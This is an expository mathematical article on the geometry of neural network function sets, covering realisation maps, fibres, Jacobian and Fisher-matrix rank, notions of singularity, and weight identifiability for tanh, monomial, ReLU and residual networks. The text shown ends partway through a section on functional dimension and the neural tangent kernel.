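# The geometry of the functions a neural network can realise: dimension, strata and singularities

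## How weights map to functions, and what counts as a singular point

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word. The architecture fixes how many layers the network has, how many units are in each layer and how they connect. Letting the weights of one architecture take all their possible values gives a family of functions. This family forms a shape in the space of all functions, with a dimension, curvature and, in places, crossings, edges or sharp tips.

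The shape of the set of functions a network can realise affects learning. Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, connect the set's dimension to the amount of data the network needs. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, trace long stalls in training to places where many weight settings give the same function.

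The possible settings of a network's N weights form ordinary flat N-dimensional space, ℝᴺ. In *Neuromanifolds*, Kohn attributes every geometric feature of the family of functions the network can realise to the rule that turns weights into functions.

### From weights to functions

A feedforward network sends its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, and between layers a fixed function σ, the activation function, acts on every coordinate. With three layers of weights the network computes

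f_w(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)),

where x is the input and w stands for all the entries of all three matrices together. Common choices of σ are the S-shaped curve tanh and the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. If σ leaves its input unchanged, the network is linear and the whole chain multiplies out to a single matrix. A linear network can do nothing that one matrix could not do, but its geometry is simple enough to work out by hand.

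The *realisation map* sends a weight setting w to the function f_w. Its image is the *function set*, the set of all functions the architecture can compute. The *fibre* over a function is the set of all weight settings that give that function.

Most papers call the function set the "neuromanifold", although it is often not a manifold. For that reason, van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) prefer the word "model" in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*. Amari and colleagues instead use "neuromanifold" for the space of weights.

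Even the smallest networks have fibres with more than one point. A network with one input x, one hidden tanh unit, one output and no biases computes a·tanh(bx). Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the weights (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the same function. If either weight is zero, the output is zero for every x, so the fibre over the zero function is the pair of lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin of the weight plane.

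### Tangent spaces and the Jacobian

A *smooth manifold* of dimension k is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space when magnified enough around any of its points. For example, a smooth curve looks like a straight line, and a smooth surface looks like a plane. The flat space at a point is called the *tangent space*, and it consists of the velocities of all smooth paths that pass through the point and stay in the set. On a sphere these velocities fill a plane. At the crossing of a figure eight they lie along two different lines, so there is no single tangent line and the figure eight is not a manifold at that point.

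For a function g of one weight w, the derivative gives the approximate change in the output when the weight changes by a small step h: g(w + h) ≈ g(w) + g′(w)h. With several weights and several outputs, the derivative is a table called the *Jacobian* J. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when weight j changes, and the approximation becomes g(w + h) ≈ g(w) + Jh.

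The *rank* of J is the number of independent directions among the vectors Jh, which are the first-order changes in the output. A step h with Jh = 0 does not change the output to first order. The rank plus the number of independent steps of this kind equals the number of weights.

The realisation map outputs an entire function, so J needs rows for enough different inputs x to capture every change in that function. For a linear network, rows for the entries of the product matrix are enough. "Jacobian rank" below always means the rank of J built this way. A *critical parameter* is a weight setting where this rank is below its maximum over all weight settings of the architecture.

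Those settings need separate treatment because the constant rank theorem, a standard result in calculus, covers all the others. If the rank equals r throughout a small region around w, then the functions reached from a small enough region around w form a smooth r-dimensional manifold, and the fibre near w is a smooth manifold of dimension N − r. The theorem always applies where the rank is largest, because a small change of the weights cannot lower the rank. Singularities can arise only where the rank drops, or where distant regions of weight space map to the same functions.

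### A network with four weights

Consider a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. The hidden unit computes v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, and the two outputs multiply that number by u₁ and u₂. The network's function is the 2×2 matrix

M = uvᵀ, with rows (u₁v₁, u₁v₂) and (u₂v₁, u₂v₂).

There are four weights and four matrix entries, but the network cannot produce every 2×2 matrix. Both rows of uvᵀ are multiples of v, so its determinant is zero, and every 2×2 matrix with determinant zero has this form. The function set is therefore the set of 2×2 matrices of rank at most one. The single equation ad − bc = 0 describes this set, where a, b, c and d are the matrix entries.

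One equation on four numbers leaves three degrees of freedom. This agrees with the general formula that Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, quote for m×n matrices of rank at most r, namely dimension r(m + n − r), which here is 1·(2 + 2 − 1) = 3. Any multiple of a matrix in the set is also in the set, so the set is a cone with its tip at the zero matrix. (Matrices of one fixed size trace out a torus in it, the surface of a doughnut, and the cone consists of all the straight lines from zero through that torus.)

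The set is a smooth three-dimensional manifold everywhere except at the tip, the zero matrix. The four matrices with a single 1 and three zeros all have rank one, as do their non-zero multiples, so the function set contains four straight lines through the zero matrix in linearly independent directions. A smooth three-dimensional manifold has only three linearly independent tangent directions at each point.

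The fibres come in two kinds as well. The vectors u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) give the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Doubling u and halving v leaves this matrix unchanged, and in general the fibre consists of the settings (tu, v/t) for every t ≠ 0. This is a smooth curve with two separate branches, one for positive t and one for negative t, which agrees with a theorem of Trager and colleagues on the connected pieces of such fibres. The fibre over the zero matrix consists of two planes in the four-dimensional weight space, u = 0 and v = 0, because uvᵀ vanishes exactly when u or v is zero. The planes meet only at the origin.

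For the Jacobian, change u by a small du and v by a small dv. The product rule gives

dM = du vᵀ + u dvᵀ.

If u and v are both non-zero, the two terms cancel only in the direction along the fibre, du = u and dv = −v, so the rank is 4 − 1 = 3. If u = 0 and v ≠ 0, the second term is zero, so only du changes the function and the rank is 2. At the origin both terms are zero and the rank is 0. A step of size 0.01 in the weights from there changes the function by roughly 0.0001, because every matrix entry is a product of two weights. The formula of Trager and colleagues for linear networks gives the same ranks. For this architecture it is 2·rk(W₂) + 2·rk(W₁) − rk(W₂)·rk(W₁), where W₁ = vᵀ, W₂ = u and rk stands for rank.

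| Weights | Jacobian rank | Fibre near these weights | Function set near this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| u ≠ 0, v ≠ 0 | 3 | smooth curve | smooth, dimension 3 |
| exactly one of u, v is 0 | 2 | smooth plane | tip of the cone |
| u = 0, v = 0 | 0 | two planes meeting at a point | tip of the cone |

A network can have critical parameters without having singular functions, although in this network every critical parameter lies over the tip. With two hidden units, the network can produce every 2×2 matrix, so its function set is flat four-dimensional space, which has no singular points. It still has critical parameters. For example, the matrix whose entries are all 1 has both critical and non-critical weight settings in its fibre. If W₂ is the identity and W₁ is the matrix itself, the rank formula gives 4, so the setting is non-critical. If W₂ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) and W₁ has rows (1,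 1) and (0, 0), the product is the same but the rank is 3, so the setting is critical.

The layers of a linear network of any depth can be reduced to a single matrix, whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer. *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) uses this reduction to turn the training of a deep linear network into a problem about one matrix of bounded rank.

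### The Fisher information matrix

Statisticians come to the same loss of rank by another road. They treat the network's output as a prediction with noise around it: the observed y equals f_w(x) plus random noise, in the simplest case Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. Each weight setting then stands for a probability distribution p(y | x, w). The *Fisher information matrix* F collects the averages

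F_ij = average of (∂ log p/∂w_i)(∂ log p/∂w_j)

over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model. It measures how strongly the distribution reacts to each weight.

With Gaussian noise the logarithm of p is −½‖y − f_w(x)‖² plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to w_i is the noise times ∂f_w(x)/∂w_i. The noise has mean zero and variance one, so it averages out of the product and leaves

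F_ij = average over x of (∂f_w(x)/∂w_i)·(∂f_w(x)/∂w_j).

For a small step h in the weights, hᵀFh is then the mean squared change in the network's output, as *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states. A natural distance between two functions is how much their outputs differ on average, and F assigns to each step in the weights the length of the resulting step among functions. Geometers call F a metric *pulled back* to the weights.

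A Riemannian metric gives every non-zero step a positive length. F may not, since a step that leaves the function unchanged has length zero. For this reason, *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a network's weight space as "singular semi-Riemannian" rather than as the Riemannian manifold assumed in classical theory. *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) similarly links a degenerate F to the Jacobian of the map from parameters to distributions, which sends some non-zero direction to zero.

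The four-weight network shows the link in numbers. If the two inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the eigenvalues of F (the squared lengths that it assigns to unit steps along its four main directions) come out as

0, |u|², |v|² and |u|² + |v|².

F has three positive eigenvalues when u and v are both non-zero, two when exactly one of them is zero, and none at the origin. These counts equal the Jacobian ranks. In general, the rank of F equals the Jacobian rank as long as the inputs are varied enough to reveal every change in the function.

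The first eigenvalue is zero everywhere, because rescaling u against v never changes the function. So F is degenerate at *every* weight setting of this network, most of which are not critical. F is degenerate whenever the rank is below the number of weights, whereas a parameter is critical only if the rank is below the architecture's own maximum, which is 3 here. ReLU networks have a similar symmetry, since multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its input) by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. From this, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) deduces that F is degenerate wherever some hidden unit has a non-zero incoming weight or bias.

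### What the word "singular" refers to

The word "singular" came into the subject through several lines of research. Hotelling in 1930 and Rao in 1945 proposed the Fisher matrix as a metric on statistical models. Shun-ichi Amari built information geometry on that idea and applied it to neural networks, where the metric degenerates. Around 2001 Sumio Watanabe brought algebraic geometry, the study of sets defined by polynomial equations, into the statistics of such models, which led to his singular learning theory. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes two decades in which researchers in Amari's and Watanabe's traditions studied the same parameter space using mostly separate vocabularies. Since about 2019 algebraic geometers have studied the function set itself, starting with linear networks and networks with polynomial activations. Marchetti and colleagues named this work neuroalgebraic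 geometry in 2025.

As a result, "singularity" in a paper about neural networks may mean any of the following:

- a *critical parameter*, as defined above. This is a point in weight space.
- a *singular point of a fibre*: a weight setting near which the fibre is not a smooth manifold, such as the origin in the four-weight network. It too lies in weight space. Murfet and colleagues have this sense in mind when they write that the set of weights matching the true distribution has singularities.
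- a *singular point of the function set*: a function near which the function set is not a smooth manifold, such as the tip of the cone.
- a *singular model*, which is a verdict on a whole architecture. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) follows Watanabe and calls a model regular if different weights always give different distributions and F is positive definite everywhere, meaning that every non-zero step has positive length. Any other model is singular.

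Three tiny maps show that these notions come apart. None of them needs a network of any size.

The map w ↦ w³ has derivative 3w², which vanishes at w = 0, so 0 is a critical parameter. But the image and the fibres have no singular points, because the image is the entire number line and every fibre is a single point.

The map **(a, b) ↦ ab** represents the linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its image is again the number line. The fibre over a non-zero number is a hyperbola, and the fibre over zero is the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. The Jacobian (b, a) has rank 0 at the origin and rank 1 everywhere else.

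The plane curve t ↦ (t² − 1, t³ − t) passes through (0, 0) twice, at t = 1 with velocity (2, 2) and at t = −1 with velocity (−2, 2). This crossing is a singular point of the image. But the velocity (2t, 3t² − 1) is never zero, so no parameter is critical, and the fibre over the crossing is two separate points. Van Oostrum and colleagues use a self-crossing curve of this kind to show that the metric on the parameters can be nondegenerate at a singular point of the model.

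| Map | Critical parameters | Singular points of fibres | Singular points of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| w³ | w = 0 | none | none |
| ab | a = b = 0 | a = b = 0 | none |
| (t² − 1, t³ − t) | none | none | (0, 0) |
| uvᵀ | u = 0 or v = 0 | u = v = 0 | zero matrix |

With noise added to the output, all four maps are singular models in Watanabe's sense. For w³ the Fisher matrix is 9w⁴, which is zero only at w = 0. For ab and uvᵀ it is degenerate everywhere. The crossing curve has a positive definite Fisher matrix everywhere and is singular only because two parameters give the same function. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines a model as regular if the Fisher matrix is positive definite at every parameter, without requiring different weights to give different functions, so the crossing curve would be regular under its definition.

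One implication holds among the table's columns, namely that a singular point of a fibre is always a critical parameter. This is because the constant rank theorem makes the fibre smooth at every other weight setting. The converse fails for the map w³. Kohn lists two sources of singular points of the image: critical points of the realisation map and special fibres. The crossing curve is an example of the second.

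The fibre alone does not determine which parameters are critical. The tanh network a·tanh(bx) and the product ab have the same fibre over zero, two crossing lines. For the product, only the crossing point is critical. For the tanh network, small changes to a and b typically move the function in two independent directions, but on either line at least one of these directions is lost, so every point on both lines is critical. The product's values form the number line, while the tanh network's functions form two sheets that touch only at the zero function, as Amari and colleagues picture it.

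Some neural networks behave like the crossing curve. In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) studied convolutional networks, which reuse one small set of weights across the whole input, with polynomial activations that map zero to zero. They proved that, for almost every such activation of high enough degree, the Jacobian has full rank at every weight setting that does not give the zero function, but the function set still crosses itself. They conclude that the notions of singularity in singular learning theory and algebraic geometry are "different and incomparable".

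## Which different weights give the same function

Some coincidences between weight settings follow from the activation function alone and occur everywhere in weight space. Others occur only at special settings, for instance where one hidden unit, or *neuron*, duplicates another. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show most of them:

f(x) = a₁σ(b₁x) + a₂σ(b₂x).

### Symmetries at every weight setting

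Exchanging (a₁, b₁) with (a₂, b₂) reorders the sum and leaves f unchanged, whatever σ is. In a deep network, the same exchange swaps two rows of a layer's incoming weight matrix and the corresponding two columns of its outgoing one. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings.

With tanh, flipping the signs of both of a neuron's weights also leaves the function unchanged, because a·tanh(bx) = (−a)·tanh(−bx). If there is a bias inside the tanh, its sign must flip too. For a typical function of a network with n neurons, orderings and flips together give 2ⁿ·n! weight settings, which is 8 for two neurons and about 3.7 billion for ten. These settings are still isolated points, so the fibre has dimension zero.

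The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks is continuous, and the monomial activations σ(z) = zʳ have a similar one:

a₁·max(0, b₁x) = (a₁/c)·max(0, cb₁x) for every c > 0,

a₁(b₁x)ʳ = (a₁/cʳ)(cb₁x)ʳ for every c ≠ 0.

Each hidden neuron has its own factor c, so the fibre gains one dimension per hidden neuron.

Linear layers have the most freedom, because there one neuron can absorb part of another:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = a₁(b₁ + tb₂) + (a₂ − ta₁)b₂ for every t.

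In matrix form this is W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁), where M is any invertible n×n matrix. If W₁ and W₂ both have rank n, the fibre has n² dimensions. For two neurons that makes four dimensions, two for rescaling the neurons separately and two for mixing them.

### Inactive and duplicate neurons

If a₂ = 0, the second neuron has no effect on the output, so b₂ can take any value. If b₂ = 0 and σ(0) = 0, the second neuron's value is always zero, so a₂ can take any value. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron *inactive* in either case. If b₁ = b₂ = b, both neurons compute σ(bx), so f(x) = (a₁ + a₂)σ(bx) and only the sum of the outgoing weights matters. A weight setting with an inactive or duplicate neuron is called a *subnetwork*, because a smaller network computes the same function.

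Two neurons can be duplicates even if their incoming weights differ. For tanh, if b₂ = −b₁, the pair's contribution depends on the outgoing weights only through a₁ − a₂. For σ(z) = zʳ, if b₂ = λb₁ for any λ, a single neuron with incoming weight b₁ and outgoing weight a₁ + λʳa₂ can replace the pair.

The fibre over a subnetwork's function is larger than usual. In a tanh layer without biases, where each neuron has d incoming and m outgoing weights, a neuron with zero outgoing weights adds d dimensions to the fibre, and one with zero incoming weights adds m. A duplicate pair also adds m, because each of the m outgoing weights can shift from one neuron to the other. For monomial activations, the rescaling symmetry already accounts for one of an inactive neuron's free directions, so the neuron adds only d − 1 or m − 1 dimensions. Kohn and colleagues give the smaller of these as a lower bound on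 the added dimensions, which also holds for duplicates.

The two-neuron tanh network is small enough that we can write out such a fibre in full. A typical function has the 8 isolated settings counted above. The function a·tanh(bx), with a and b non-zero, needs only one neuron, and its fibre consists of twelve straight lines in the four-dimensional weight space. On eight of the lines, one neuron computes the whole function and the other is inactive. On the remaining four, the neurons are duplicates up to sign. The lines meet at points such as (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (a, b, 0, b), which is on one line where the second neuron is inactive and another where the neurons are duplicates. Moving along the duplicate line from this point transfers the outgoing weight from the first neuron to the second, until the first is inactive.

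In this way, we can move along a path from any of these settings to any other, including its sign-flipped and reordered copies, without changing the function at any point. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) studies larger tanh networks with removable neurons and the connectedness of their fibres.

### When the function determines the weights

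The activation determines whether these are the only coincidences. Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that for tanh networks with one hidden layer, the function determines the weights up to reordering and sign flips, provided that no network with fewer neurons computes the same function.

One way to see why is to let the input x be a complex number. Since tanh z = sinh z / cosh z, tanh z becomes infinite wherever cosh z = 0, at the points z = ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on, which are called *poles*. The neuron a·tanh(bx + c) therefore has its poles on the vertical line with real part −c/b, and the lowest one above the real axis is at height π/(2|b|). Near a pole p the neuron behaves like (a/b)/(x − p).

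Suppose the poles of a function have real part 1/2, the lowest one above the real axis is at height π/4, and the coefficient there is 3/2. Then |b| = 2. Choosing b = 2 gives c = −1 and a = 3, so the neuron is 3·tanh(2x − 1). Choosing b = −2 flips all three signs and gives −3·tanh(−2x + 1), which is the same function.

With several neurons, some may have their poles on the same vertical line. Unless two neurons are duplicates, the lowest pole on each line comes only from the neuron with the largest |b|, so no other neuron can cancel it. One can identify that neuron from this pole, subtract it from the function and repeat. For a network with several inputs, the same argument works along straight lines through the input space.

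Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks in 1994. According to *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020), this was the first such theorem for networks with several hidden layers. The theorem recovers the number of layers, their widths and the weights, provided the weights and biases avoid certain exceptional values.

Fefferman's proof also uses singularities at complex inputs. Near a pole p of a first-layer neuron, the neuron's value grows like r/(x − p) for some constant r. A second-layer neuron applies tanh to a multiple of that value plus other terms. This argument grows without limit as x approaches p, and it takes the values ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2, …, where tanh has its poles, at infinitely many points that converge to p. These points are poles of the second-layer neuron. With a third layer, poles converge to each of these points as well, so the number of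 layers can be read from how many times the pattern is nested.

Fefferman asked for weaker assumptions and other activations. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) called finding the exact conditions, even for tanh alone, "likely a rather formidable task". A year later, *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* presented a solution for tanh. It derives the fibres from identities in which shifted and scaled copies of the activation sum to a constant, such as tanh(z) + tanh(−z) = 0.

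That description is complete unless some non-trivial network computes the zero function, because adding such a network to another would not change the other's function. This cannot happen with tanh networks. *Singular parameters and missing limits in neural PDE solvers* (2026) relies on a "null-net theorem", which rules out zero output everywhere for any regular deep tanh network. Regular means roughly that the network has no inactive or duplicate neurons.

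Monomial networks follow the same pattern if the degree r is large. Finkel and colleagues proved that the function then determines generic weights up to reordering and rescaling. *Generic* weights are all those outside a set of measure zero defined by equations. Kohn and colleagues point out that the proof also shows that weights are unique in this sense exactly when they are not a subnetwork. If two networks compute the same function, their difference is a sum of r-th powers of polynomials that equals zero. By a polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem, this is impossible for large r unless some of the polynomials are proportional, and the proportional polynomials show which neurons in the two networks correspond.

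The condition on r matters. For r = 2,

(x cos θ + y sin θ)² + (−x sin θ + y cos θ)² = x² + y²

for every angle θ, so two squaring neurons have a continuous rotation that neither reordering nor rescaling explains.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

ReLU networks have more redundancy, because a neuron that is switched off for some inputs can conceal what other weights do there. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network of seven weights,

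max(0, a₁·max(0, b₁x + c₁) + a₂·max(0, b₂x + c₂) + e).

If c₂ = −1 and the other six weights are 1, the output is 1 up to x = −1, then rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and with slope 2 after that. Five numbers describe this function and its neighbours: two bend points, two slopes and the starting height. The fibre therefore has 7 − 5 = 2 dimensions, one for each rescaling.

Let a₂ = b₂ = 1 and set the other five weights to −1. The output is max(0, x − 2). The first neuron is on for x < −1, but there it only makes the last unit's negative input more negative, so small changes to a₁, b₁ and c₁ have no effect. The remaining four weights affect the function only through the position of its bend and the slope after it. This fibre has five dimensions, even though each hidden neuron is on for some inputs and no weight is zero.

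*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) calls any redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling a *hidden symmetry* and describes four mechanisms that produce one.

The simplest case is a neuron that outputs zero for every input. From the second hidden layer onwards, a neuron receives only values h₁, h₂, … that are zero or positive, so one that computes max(0, −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) always outputs zero. Its incoming weights and bias can vary without changing the function as long as its output stays zero, and its outgoing weights can take any values. In a network whose layers all have the same width, one such neuron reduces the number of directions in which the function can change by about twice that width.

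A smaller loss occurs when two neurons in consecutive layers are never on together. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the earlier neuron outputs zero or the later one is off and outputs zero whatever it receives. In the seven-weight example, a₁ is such a weight.

A later layer can also flatten detail from earlier layers. If the earlier layers produce a surface with many folds and the next neuron passes on only the part above a threshold, the weights that shape the folds below the threshold can vary without changing the network's function.

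The last mechanism arises when the values reaching a neuron lie in a smaller flat space than the layer's width allows. Let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x + 1). For x ≥ 0 these satisfy h₂ = h₁ + 1, so the points (h₁, h₂) lie on a line in the plane. The next neuron, max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 5), is on only for x > 2, and

max(0, (1 + t)h₁ + (1 − t)h₂ − 5 + t)

is the same function of x for every t < 5. Geometrically, the boundary on which the neuron switches turns about the point where it meets the line.

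In every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer, hidden symmetries occupy regions of positive volume in weight space, whereas the settings in which some weight is exactly zero have zero volume. How often random weights fall in a region with hidden symmetries depends on the network's width and depth (discussed in a later section).

### Recovering weights from bends

In other regions the function still determines the weights, and the places where the function bends help identify them. A first-layer ReLU neuron switches between off and on at a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs). A neuron in a later layer switches at a surface that bends where it crosses the switching surface of an earlier neuron.

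Suppose a network has first-layer neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and a second-layer neuron max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). The second-layer neuron's boundary follows x₂ = 1 while x₁ is negative, turns at (0, 1) where it crosses the boundary of h₁, follows x₁ + x₂ = 1 to (1, 0), and turns there, at the boundary of h₂, to follow x₁ = 1. If both boundaries are fully visible in the output at such a crossing, the straight one belongs to the earlier layer and the angled one to the later layer. The position of a boundary gives the neuron's incoming weights up to scale, the angle of the turn gives the strength of the connection between the two neurons, and the change of slope across the boundary gives the outgoing weights.

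Rolnick and Kording turned this idea into an algorithm in 2020. It requires the boundaries of every pair of neurons in adjacent layers to cross, and every bend near the crossings to remain visible in the output.

The location of the bends may not reveal which side of a boundary a neuron is on. For instance,

max(0, x − 3) + max(0, −x) + 3 = max(0, 3 − x) + max(0, x).

The two networks bend at the same points, x = 0 and x = 3, but each neuron is on where its counterpart is off. They still compute the same function because the slopes of the two neurons add up to zero. Such cancellations don't occur for generic weights in a network with several inputs.

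At exceptional weights, it can even be ambiguous which layer produces which bend in the function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, give the example min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), which bends along three rays that start at (1, 0). They give three weight settings for this function, and in each one the first layer produces a different ray.

They also distinguish several claims that earlier work had tended to treat as one. Rolnick and Kording's algorithm shows that no *other weights satisfying its conditions* give the same function, but weights that violate the conditions might. Phuong and Lampert, also in 2020, proved uniqueness among generic weights for networks whose layers never get wider. Weights are *identifiable* in the full sense only if every setting that gives the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy of them.

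In 2023 Grigsby and colleagues argued that identifiable weights fill a region of positive volume whenever no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar found a weakness in that construction. All the neurons of a later layer can be off near a crossing of boundaries from earlier layers, which removes the crossing from the output. Their example network has two inputs and three layers of two neurons each, and its third layer is off near a crossing between boundaries from the first two layers.

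The paper's own theorem covers every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Each of these architectures has an open set of identifiable weights, so weights in this set remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change. The next section uses this result to derive the dimension of the function set.

The proof builds a network layer by layer. Within a chosen region, the boundaries of each layer's neurons are nearly parallel and cut the region into slabs. At least one neuron per layer is on for every input there, which prevents later layers from hiding earlier bends. The next layer's boundaries run across all the slabs, which produces the crossings with the earlier boundaries. Small changes to the weights preserve all these properties.

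The proof must still exclude exceptional weights that might give the same functions. These weights form a set of lower dimension, so the functions they produce cannot fill an open piece of the function set. The proof considers only weights whose functions cannot also be produced by exceptional weights.

The case of networks with a layer of width one remains open. In these networks, all neurons after that layer depend on the input through a single number, so their boundaries cannot cross. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some such architectures have no identifiable weights.

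### Redundancy without a removable neuron

In shallow tanh networks and monomial networks of high degree, if the weights have any redundancy beyond the usual symmetries, some neuron can be removed without changing the function. Grillo and Montúfar show that this is false for ReLU networks. They call weights *minimal* if no network with the same number of layers computes the same function with fewer neurons in some layer and no more in any other. They construct an open set of minimal weights that can still be varied continuously, in ways other than the usual rescalings, without changing the function.

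The construction needs at least two hidden layers, with at least four neurons in the last hidden layer and at least two in every other layer, including the output. Two neurons in the last hidden layer have only positive incoming weights and positive biases. The values that reach them are never negative, so each neuron's pre-activation z is always positive and max(0, z) = z. Both neurons therefore act as linear neurons, and the mixing symmetry of linear layers applies to them.

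For example, let u = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and v = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 be the inputs to the two ReLUs, and let the vectors p and q hold their outgoing weights. Then

p·max(0, u) + q·max(0, v) = p·max(0, u + tv) + (q − tp)·max(0, v)

for every t > −1/2, because all the incoming weights and biases stay positive in that range. In general the mixing matrix M has four free entries. Two of those directions are the ordinary rescalings of the two neurons, which leaves two that are hidden.

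A pair of linear neurons usually cannot be compressed, and the proof compares dimensions. Each fibre has two hidden directions, so the constructed functions form a set with two dimensions fewer than the whole function set. Removing a neuron lowers the dimension by at least three, because its incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all removed. Rescaling made one of these directions redundant, but the bias makes up for it. The functions of smaller networks therefore have too few dimensions to cover the constructed set, and every function in that set that they miss has only minimal weights in this architecture.

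So one ReLU architecture can have regions of weight space where the function determines the weights and others where it does not, even among minimal weights. This cannot happen in polynomial networks, because if one generic weight setting is identifiable, all generic settings are. Nobody yet knows how much of a ReLU network's weight space each kind of region occupies.

### What skip connections change

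The networks so far pass each layer's output only to the next layer. Most large modern networks also have *skip connections*, which add the input of a layer or block of layers to its output. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, study networks of constant width d in which layer l computes

f_l = f_{l−1} + σ(W_l f_{l−1} + b_l).

If σ is a polynomial of degree at least five with generic coefficients, then no other weights give the same function as a generic choice of weights, so even reordering the neurons changes the function. If σ(z) = zʳ and r is even, the only change that preserves the function is to flip the signs of all the weights and the bias entering a neuron, which gives 2^(Ld) settings in a network of L layers. If r is odd, no change preserves it.

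In a plain network, swapping two neurons doesn't change the function if the corresponding columns of the next matrix are swapped too. Here each neuron's value is added to a particular coordinate, which the skip connections carry unchanged to the output, so swapping two neurons would add their values to the wrong coordinates. Rescaling a neuron doesn't preserve the function either, because its value is added directly, with no outgoing weight to compensate.

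This depends on each block having a single weight matrix. Blocks in practical networks often have two, with hidden neurons in between, and reordering those neurons still leaves the function unchanged.

The proof is short enough to sketch for σ(z) = z³. Suppose two networks of this kind compute the same function. For one output coordinate, let p and q be the numbers that enter the last activation in the two networks, and let u and v be the values carried past it by the skip connection. Then p³ + u = q³ + v, or

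(p − q)(p² + pq + q²) = v − u.

For generic weights, p is a polynomial in the inputs of some degree R, and q, u and v have degree at most R. If p and q were different, the left side would have degree at least 2R, but the right side cannot have degree that high. So p = q and u = v. This determines the last layer's weights, as long as the coordinates of the previous layer's output and the constant 1 are linearly independent. The same argument then applies one layer down.

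The required degree does not grow with the size of the network. It is at least three for monomials with biases and at least two without. Dahlgren and colleagues contrast this with the known proofs for plain networks, where the degree bounds grow with the square of the width. At width 10, one such bound on the degree r is r > 2053 for monomials, and another is r ≥ 914 for generic polynomials without biases. These are limits of the proofs, and plain networks may well be identifiable up to their usual symmetries at much lower degrees.

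Residual networks can still have larger fibres at special weights. In a two-layer residual network of width two with squaring neurons, suppose the first neuron has incoming weights (0, 0) in the first layer and (γ, 0) in the second, while the second neuron has (α, 0) in the first layer and (β, 0) in the second. The second output is x₂ + (α² + β²)x₁², so for fixed γ, all points (α, β) on a circle centred at the origin give the same function.

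On the other hand, setting all the weights of this network to zero gives a fibre with only one point. The output then equals the input, and any non-zero weight would add a square that nothing else could cancel. In a plain network, zero weights give the zero function, which has one of the largest fibres. Dahlgren and colleagues leave open which special weights of a residual network have enlarged fibres.

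## How many dimensions the function set has, and where that number changes

The dimension of the function set is the number of weights N minus the dimension of the generic fibre:

dim(function set) = N − dim(generic fibre).

This is the constant rank theorem, applied where the Jacobian rank is largest.

The fibres described in the previous section therefore give the dimension of the function set. A tanh network with d inputs, one layer of n hidden neurons, m outputs and no biases typically has isolated points as fibres, so the dimension of its function set equals the number of weights, n(d + m). If the neurons are linear instead, and n is at most d and m, they can be mixed without changing the function, which gives the typical fibre n² dimensions. That leaves n(d + m − n) for the function set, which is the known dimension of the set of m × d matrices of rank at most n. With ten inputs, ten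 outputs and five hidden neurons, the function set has 100 dimensions for the tanh network and 75 for the linear one.

The rule fails for atypical fibres. In the four-weight network uvᵀ, the typical fibre is a curve, so the function set has dimension 4 − 1 = 3. The fibre over the zero matrix has two dimensions, so using it would incorrectly give 4 − 2 = 2.

### Functional dimension

In practice, we compute the Jacobian rank by choosing a finite batch Z of inputs and stacking the network's outputs on them into one list. The Jacobian of this list, J_Z, has one column for each of the N weights and one row per output number. Its rank is the *batch functional dimension*. Grigsby and colleagues define the *functional dimension* of a weight setting as the largest rank that any finite batch gives. Some batch of N inputs always reaches this maximum, because the rank can't exceed the number of columns.

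ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the definition needs inputs at which the output varies smoothly with the weights. For almost every weight setting, almost every input qualifies. An exception is the setting a = b = 0 for the single neuron max(0, ax + b), where no input qualifies.

The *neural tangent kernel*, a standard tool for analysing training, leads to the same number. For a network with one output, it is the function

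K(x, y) = Σᵢ (∂f_w(x)/∂wᵢ)·(∂f_w(y)/∂wᵢ).

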